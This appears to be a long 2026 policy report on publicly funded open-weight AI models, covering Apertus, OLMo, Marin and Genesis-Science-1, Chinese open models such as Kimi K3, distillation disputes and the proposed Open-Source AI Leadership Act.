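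After a year, Apertus had passed four million downloads and found practical uses, but weaknesses on key tasks still made it less competitive, according to *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts 153.6 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in February 2026 alone, or about 5.5 million a day. Download counts are a rough measure, because automated tests fetch small models repeatedly, while a company may download a model once and serve thousands of people with it. Still, measurement error can't explain most of a difference this large.

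Open developers usually lack user records. To make up for this, the Swiss team behind Apertus arranged in September 2026 to receive feedback that users of Lumo, an AI assistant from the Swiss company Proton, choose to share (Netzwoche, *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen*, 2026).

### OLMo and the people who left

Ai2's OLMo models have received more public money than most. In August 2025, NSF and Nvidia awarded the institute a combined $152 million, about half from each, to build fully open models for science. Ai2's *NSF OMAI* lists the models produced under the award. The most important was Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025 with its data, code and intermediate versions, and updated in December. The largest Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, came close on reasoning tests to a Qwen model of the same size trained on about six times as much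 text.

This is a good result for the money, but Ai2 was competing among smaller models. The Chinese company Xiaomi released an open-weight model with 309 billion parameters in the same month as the Olmo 3 update. According to Wiggers (2026) in *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, Ai2 has since published training software that can handle models with trillions of parameters. It was still preparing the next generation of Olmo in October 2026.

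The award, however, averages about $30 million a year, roughly an eighth of the $255 million budget worked out above. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down in March 2026 to pursue research at the largest scale. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that "the cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary" and that the board had to ask whether donations were best spent on trying to keep up.

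Microsoft then recruited Farhadi and several colleagues, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*. One of them, Hannaneh Hajishirzi, was a co-principal investigator on the NSF project. They are keeping their university posts, so the public has not lost them altogether. But their move supports Glenn Lockwood's objection that public projects will struggle to keep leading engineers. A government that raised the computing budget without raising salaries would make the problem worse.

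### Gifts and partnerships

Marin shows how much an open project can do with donated computing power. Its 535-billion-parameter model is training on computing power given by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. The first and longest stage of training was due to finish on 1 December 2026. The team publishes its code, experiments and training logs as it works, and it used runs 300 times smaller to predict the model's score on a standard test. Other laboratories can therefore learn from failed experiments as well as from the finished model. But a donor may not give again, so gifts are a poor basis for an institution that has to produce a new model every year.

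The US Department of Energy is trying a partnership instead. In August 2026 it launched an initiative to produce open-weight models for science, starting with Genesis-Science-1 (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). The start-up Arcee will secure the computing power and train the model, while scientists at the national laboratories supply material, set realistic research tasks and check the results, according to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026).

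This division of labour makes sense because the laboratories have expertise and data that a company can't easily buy. The U.S. Department of Energy lists the weights, a technical report and demonstration material as parts of the planned release, but not the training data. Contributors can also set terms for how the project handles what they provide. The result may therefore be less open than Apertus or Olmo, even though public scientists helped make it.

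### Three explanations for the shortfall

DeepSeek V3 is strong evidence against the simplest version of the usual explanation for why Apertus fell short, which is that it lacked the money for a large enough final training run. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly half as many as Apertus's. It came out nine months before Apertus, and Lambert and Brand credit it with putting Chinese open models ahead of American ones in a popular ranking based on users' votes.

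Money may still have mattered at other stages. DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, had already bought about 10,000 chips, which let its researchers experiment. The ATOM Project calls for chips on the same scale. A funder should therefore worry less about the size of the final run than about whether the team can afford to try many designs first and refine the model afterwards.

Another explanation is that governments divide their money among too many projects. Suppose Europe has 10 million hours on H100-class chips to give away. A single project could perform 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, more than twice what Apertus needed. If 20 projects shared the hours equally, each could perform 7 × 10²³, less than twice what BLOOM used in 2022.

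OpenEuroLLM, the European Union's main attempt to pool its efforts, avoids some of this waste by working on a common family of models. But its budget of €37.4 million averages less than €2 million for each of its 20 institutions, which also have to agree on the design. In 2025, South Korea instead selected five teams to build national models and planned to drop the weaker ones in stages until two remained. A contest like this pays for some work that the state then abandons, but it lets officials see results before they concentrate the money.

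Concentration alone is not enough, since Apertus and OLMo each come from one organised team and still trail. It also does not require a single laboratory. Lambert wants several strong centres, partly so that one failure does not end the whole effort, and China had at least five good open laboratories when the ATOM Project began.

The last explanation is that public developers obey rules on data that their rivals ignore. The Apertus team respected websites' opt-outs and removed personal information from its data. In 2025 Dongyang Fan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Apertus, tested how opt-outs affect performance by training small models with and without the affected pages. They found almost no difference in general knowledge, but performance fell in specialised fields such as biomedicine when material from major publishers was missing.

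If that holds for larger models, data rules explain little of the gap in general ability but more of the gap in expert knowledge. A government could narrow the knowledge gap by buying licences from publishers, which would probably be cheaper than buying more chips. Closed developers also usually forbid distillation, and this restriction may matter more than the data rules. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's progress to distillation, but a public university can hardly ignore the ban.

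None of the three explanations is sufficient, but the evidence best supports a version of the first, in which these teams could pay for one good training run but not for the experiments, repeated releases and experienced staff that make the next run better.

### What a model behind the frontier can do

Whether this matters depends on what the public model is for. Lambert and Brand find that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of downloads of open language models. A public laboratory can afford to train many models of that size. But Alibaba and others also give theirs away, so a public model needs to offer something the free ones lack.

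An open model can give researchers a full record of how it learned. Ai2's small Olmicro models come with versions saved throughout training, so scientists can see when an ability appears and test the effect of changing the training recipe from that point. Ai2 says outside researchers have used its open models to find unexpected behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge and copied text. Old models can stay useful for research. A tiny model from the 2023 Pythia family had 13.4 million downloads by May 2026 and was still among the ten most downloaded in its size class.

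Researchers can't answer every question with small models. Safety researchers need current models to study deception, as Amodei argues, and Open Athena thinks scientists must build and study the most advanced models to understand them fully. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 partly meet this need without public money, but researchers who want to trace a behaviour to the training data need a large, fully open model. Marin may provide one. If it does, governments should find out how much researchers learn from it before paying for another.

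In narrow scientific work, a small specialised model can rival a much larger one. The Marin project trained a one-billion-parameter DNA model that Open Athena describes as competitive with a 40-billion-parameter model, using about 1,980 times less computation. One success does not mean similar reductions are possible in other sciences, but it suggests a government should look for them before paying for larger models.

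Public services also have uses for modest models. The Swiss canton of Ticino translates internal documents with an adapted version of Apertus, according to Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*. The university EPFL has built a system, based partly on Apertus, for creating fully open medical models, according to Netzwoche's *EPFL macht Apertus und Co. fit für das Gesundheitswesen* (2026). A translation office needs accuracy in its own languages and privacy for its documents, and it gains little from a model that can prove theorems.

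The case for models in smaller languages is similar, but officials should first compare a new model with an adapted one. Suppose training from scratch costs $10 million, while adapting a free model to the same language costs $1 million. The new model then has to be worth at least $9 million more to its users than the adapted one. It might be, if hospitals or courts need to know what is in the training data, or if the free models have seen so little of the language that adapting them works badly. Otherwise the money would do more good paying for recordings, texts and tests in that language, which every developer could use.

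The funder of a model for a small language should judge it by how many of the language's speakers use it and how well it serves them, rather than by downloads. Lambert and Brand propose a fairer measure than raw download counts, which divides a model's downloads by those that the tenth most popular model of its size had at the same age. But among models with one to five billion parameters, that benchmark is 1.5 million downloads after 60 days, which a model for a language with 60,000 speakers will never reach.

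A government that wants a model near the frontier would need to spend perhaps $250 million a year on one laboratory, pay salaries that compete with Microsoft's, and keep doing so long enough to learn from several releases. The United States or the European Union could afford that. A country the size of Switzerland would probably do better to share a laboratory with other countries and spend its own money on the languages, data and public services that nobody else will pay for.

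## Do open models help the country that funds them or its rivals?

When a country funds an open model, people in rival countries can download the weights as soon as its own citizens can. Opponents of such funding conclude that it would help competitors. Supporters reply that it would attract foreign users and, through them, bring the country influence. China is the best case for testing both claims, because its companies have released most of the strongest open-weight models. But the Chinese state pays for less of this work than its enthusiasm for open source might suggest.

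### What Beijing pays for

China's "AI+" plan of August 2025 sets targets for using AI in science, industry, public services and government. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes widespread adoption as the plan's organising principle. Open models suit this aim because a factory or hospital can adapt one without paying a licence fee. The plan also encourages academic institutions to count open-source contributions alongside publications when judging researchers' work, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford brief.

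Most of China's public funding for AI goes to computing and to AI's users. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) explains that the plan, which guides policy until 2030, calls for national computing clusters, government purchases of computing services and lower computing costs for small firms. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by up to half, although data centres in those regions were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity. The state also subsidises customers' use of models. Local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI.

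China provides much less direct funding for open models. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, the Five-Year Plan's line about promoting open-source systems has no connection to AI. The better-known promise to "support the development of open-source AI communities" comes from the government's annual work report. ChinaTalk found that funding for open-source development had not materialised, while the state had invested far more in chips. DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, though Z.ai has state investors.

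China's experience is therefore good evidence about what open releases do for a country that subsidises computing and adoption, but weaker evidence about what a government would gain by paying to train an open model itself.

### Why companies open their models, and why some stopped

Chinese companies have commercial reasons to release weights. American export controls limit their supply of advanced chips, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). If a company lacks the chips to serve its customers, releasing the weights lets other companies host its model. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Scientific American, *China's open AI strategy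 is changing the race*). Openness also helps with trust. A Z.ai executive quoted by Cheung and Wang said the company could not enter the American market with a closed model because customers there would not accept its API.

Free weights bring in little money. In spring 2026 Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus only through its own cloud service, and Z.ai released GLM-5-Turbo as a closed model. According to ChinaTalk, this was because Chinese laboratories needed revenue and could not raise nearly as much money as American ones. Alibaba also has a large cloud business, so it can earn more than a start-up can by making customers use its own service.

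The turn towards closed models was only partial. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot released those of Kimi K3 in July. Alibaba then resumed publishing the weights of its most powerful models with Qwen 3.8 but, as Moonshot had, asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). ByteDance still keeps its Doubao models closed. Chinese companies seem to be settling on publishing weights when they need users or hosts and charging when they can.

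The Chinese government could also stop companies from releasing open models. Commerce Ministry officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*. At a court roundtable in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers of regulation. Developers of basic models would only have to file paperwork, frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and models that affect national security would mostly stay closed.

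Webster thinks Beijing has not decided which open releases to allow. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for more open source but also for security and control. Chinese officials may also expect American laboratories, which are ahead, to run into new dangers first, which would give them time to block a Chinese release. Moonshot has since published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the talks did not end frontier releases.

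### Who learns from published weights

Open models do help rivals, and the clearest example is Llama, released by the American company Meta. Meinhardt and colleagues recount that many Chinese laboratories built their early language models on it. Llama gave them a working design and saved them the cost of training from scratch.

American companies now benefit from Chinese open models too. DeepSeek's releases popularised two techniques in open models: using only part of a large model for each token, and having a model work through intermediate steps before it answers. Both are now standard in leading models, according to Luong. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported that Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service.

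American laboratories may get more from a published Chinese method than Chinese laboratories do, because they have far more chips to apply it with. Four American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion, by one estimate that Luong cites. Another estimate puts the Chinese figure at $98 billion. This fits Bostrom's point that when computing is scarce, openness favours whoever owns the most of it. An American release at the frontier would be more worrying for Washington, since it would give Chinese developers something they could not yet build. It would also narrow the leader's margin, which may leave less time for safety work.

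### The "two loops" argument

Luong argues that openness strengthens China through two feedback loops:

- In the digital loop, a laboratory publishes a model, other developers adapt it, and the laboratory and its Chinese competitors use their improvements in the next one.
- In the physical loop, cheap open models spread through factories, warehouses and robots. These produce data that nobody can collect from the internet, and developers use the data to build better models for industry.

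A factory doesn't need a frontier model to spot faulty parts, so export controls on advanced chips do little to stop it from using AI for inspection. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong where AI-assisted inspection cut repair rates by 20% and saved more than a million yuan (about $140,000) a year.

Good evidence supports the digital loop, because Chinese laboratories visibly build on each other's models. For example, ByteDance adapted an Alibaba model to write video captions, and the adapted version was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025.

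The physical loop is more speculative. The Guangdong factory shows that AI can save money, but not that its data improved anyone else's model. Factories may keep their data to themselves, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered". The loop also depends more on having factories than on training the model. A German car maker can download Qwen, adapt it with its own production data and keep the result. If it runs the model on its own machines, Alibaba learns nothing from it. Open weights therefore let other manufacturing countries copy the part of the strategy that Luong considers most threatening.

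### How many people use Chinese models

Every measure of adoption covers only part of the market, and several come from organisations with a stake in the result. The ATOM Project, which supplied much of the download data, campaigns for American open models, and its case is stronger if China is ahead. Luong's employer exists to advise Congress on risks from China.

| Measure | Finding | Main weakness |
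|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads, August 2024 to August 2025 | Chinese developers 17.1%, American developers 15.8% | Counts automated and repeated downloads, but not private copies |
| New adapted models on Hugging Face, September 2025 | 63% built on Chinese models | Counts a hobbyist's experiment the same as a widely used product |
| Open models released by the end of 2025, counted by Epoch AI | 337 Chinese, 622 American | Measures supply, not use |
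| An investor's rough estimate | 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models | Not a survey |

The first two rows come from Meinhardt and colleagues and the other two from Luong. The claim that China has "overtaken" America makes China's lead in downloads sound larger than it was. The lead over that year was 1.3 percentage points, and about two-thirds of downloads were of models from neither country's developers. The figure for adapted models is stronger evidence of influence, because modifying a model and publishing the result takes some effort.

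The reported number of open models can also depend on how they are counted. China's government claimed 1,509 open releases by July 2025, several times Epoch AI's figure. Luong warns that some counts treat every adapted version as a new model.

Shares of traffic on OpenRouter are more recent but no easier to interpret. Open-weight models from all countries had 69.1% of the tokens in the snapshot that Tunguz reported. OpenRouter's customers can probably switch to a cheaper model more easily than most. The data also exclude the use of closed models that many businesses buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the use of open models on private machines. At least 72 Chinese local government agencies had installed versions of DeepSeek's models by March 2025, according to a report cited by Meinhardt and colleagues, and none of that traffic would pass through OpenRouter.

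A small sample can also be very different from the whole. Suppose OpenRouter handles 1% of the world's tokens and open models have 69% of them. Open models' world share would be about 20.5% if they have 20% of the other 99%, and about 50.2% if they have 50% of it, so the OpenRouter figure barely affects the result. Tokens also measure the amount of text processed rather than the number of users or the money spent, so one company running agents all night can outweigh thousands of people asking short questions.

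Surveys could reach companies that run models privately, but they would need to ask which country's models those companies use. Mozilla found that 79% of developers who add AI features use open models, but this figure combines models from all countries. The evidence shows that Chinese models have many users outside China, though not their precise share of the world market.

### Kimi K3 and the ban Washington considered

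Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In tests by the evaluation company Arena, it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see). On Arena's broader text ranking, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best model until June, and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

Arena ranks models by which answers users prefer, so its rankings are a poor guide to reliability on long tasks. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Moonshot itself said K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in some areas. The analyst Max Weinbach told MarketWatch that a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was better and cheaper than K3.

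The launch of K3 revived an argument inside the Trump administration. In 2025 officials had considered putting Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist and making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked those plans, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). After the launch, officials discussed sanctions, the blacklist again, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. By August, after an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration had backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cites New York Times reporting.

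The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) that he did not support a ban, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also opposed one. These accounts could both be true if the companies wanted restrictions short of a ban. Still, both companies would have gained from any measure that made Chinese models harder to use.

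A ban would have been difficult to enforce against anyone who already had the weights, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out. The United States also has no law designed to control published weights, according to Cheung and Wang. The Biden administration's rule on exporting model weights exempted those already published, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule before it took effect.

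Much of the cost of a ban would have fallen on American customers. In January 2026 Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although the two had the same score on a widely used index. A company that processes 100 billion tokens a year would pay $120,000 for the Chinese model and $481,000 for the American one, so a ban that forced it to switch would cost it $361,000 a year. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, would lose much less, and nothing if the company had been running the free weights itself.

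### Distillation as a dispute between states

Some American officials think Chinese laboratories are giving away American technology. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo that accused foreign companies of exploiting American models and singled out China (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). The government promised to share more information with American developers, to help them detect large-scale distillation and to look for ways to punish it (Bloomberg, 2026, *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals*). After K3 appeared, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day.

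The dates limit how much Fable could have contributed to K3. Fable 5 came out in June, and Washington's directive then took it off sale for more than two weeks, so customers had access for about four weeks at most before K3's launch. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers to refine a model that was nearly finished, but it could hardly have trained all of K3 on them. Earlier Claude models might have contributed more, if Moonshot distilled them too.

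Closed models can be distilled too, but publishing the weights makes distillation easier because the developer can no longer see or limit the queries. If the licence allows distillation, the developer also has no grounds to complain. DeepSeek used its own R1 model to train smaller models based on Qwen and Llama, then released them. A government that funds an open model should expect foreign developers to distil it, and should decide beforehand whether that is acceptable.

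### What the Open-Source AI Leadership Act would do

In response, Representative Gabe Evans, a Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August 2026 to promote American open models. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to find out what discourages people from using these models, work with companies and start-ups to remove those barriers, and develop policies to help the models compete at home and abroad.

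The department would also have to assess leading models from "foreign adversaries" for risks such as leaks of personal data, censorship, weak safeguards and help with weapons. It would publish the results and compare the models with American ones on cost, performance and adoption, according to Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). To count as American, a model must come from US persons and not from an entity that a hostile state controls. It is unclear from the summary whether an American model built on Kimi's weights would qualify.

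Neither Evans's summary nor the bill's official title, as given in PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026), describes a grant programme. The bill promotes adoption, but the main obstacle may be the supply of good models. The analyst Sam Bresnick told Fortune (2026) that companies choose Chinese AI for its "cost and fine-tunability". A government report can warn a company about Qwen's weaknesses, but it can't make an American alternative cheaper or better. If the department applies the same tests to both countries' models, the public comparisons could still be useful, particularly to small companies that can't afford their own tests.

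The bill's last reported step was approval by a House subcommittee on 1 September. It still needs approval from the full committee and both chambers, and the president's signature, or it will lapse in early January 2027. Its prospects are poor, since none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

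Chinese state media took the bill as a compliment to China. In *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), Global Times called it a sign of "deep-seated anxiety in Washington".

### Countries without frontier laboratories

Most countries must, in practice, choose between foreign models. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models overnight, and the Chinese government has considered restricting access to Chinese models. A country that has downloaded an open model can keep using it whatever either government decides.

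An open model is a useful fallback even for a country that prefers a closed one. Suppose a health ministry pays $10 million a year for a closed service and could run an open model for $7 million, including staff and rented chips. If the closed model is worth $2 million a year more to its hospitals, the ministry has reason to switch only if the service costs more than $9 million. It could therefore save $1 million a year by credibly threatening to switch, which would require some engineers who had already tried the open model.

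Singapore's national AI programme has chosen the Chinese model Qwen as the base for its main language model. China is also offering open models as aid. In July, 29 countries became founding members of its World AI Cooperation Organization, which is meant to help developing countries catch up. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese legal scholar, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards and rules as well.

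That is a prediction, and open weights make it less certain. A permissive licence doesn't oblige anyone to adopt China's rules, and if a model avoids subjects Beijing dislikes, local developers can retrain it, provided they notice the gaps. Dependence is more likely to come from the services and computing power needed to run the model. Huawei sells DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa, and a ministry that uses them through that service relies on Huawei much as it would on an American provider. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that open weights shift the cost of computing to the countries that adopt them. Those countries also need someone to train the next model.

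Other countries are best off when both the United States and China release good open models, because neither can then threaten to cut off access. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes China's models and its governance proposals as a potent combined offer, but notes that limits on foreign downloads would be a problem for it. An American open model of similar quality would weaken that offer more than a ban on Kimi would, because a ban would not give a hospital in Nairobi an alternative.

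### Who gains what

| Benefit | What the funding country gets | What others get |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Outside improvements, if developers publish them | The weights at once, which help most when a rival is behind |
| Market share | Users and publicity, but little revenue unless hosts pay | Cheaper AI for customers and lower prices for competing developers |
| Security | A model its ministries can run offline on secret data | The same ability, for rival armies and criminals as well as allies |
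| Bargaining power | Some influence through later models, chips and cloud services | A fallback if either power cuts off access |

Whether open models help a country more than its rivals depends on where that country starts. China was behind, so its companies gave away little that American laboratories lacked. It was also short of chips, so releasing the models openly gained those companies users they could not have served themselves. The United States would give away much more if it published a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.2.

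The United States would give away very little by funding an open model slightly weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chinese developers already have something better, so the weights would hardly help them, although new training methods might. Such a model could still give American businesses and foreign governments an alternative to Chinese ones. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, trailed Kimi by almost three months in early December, so it could improve by about that much before the argument that open models arm China has much force.
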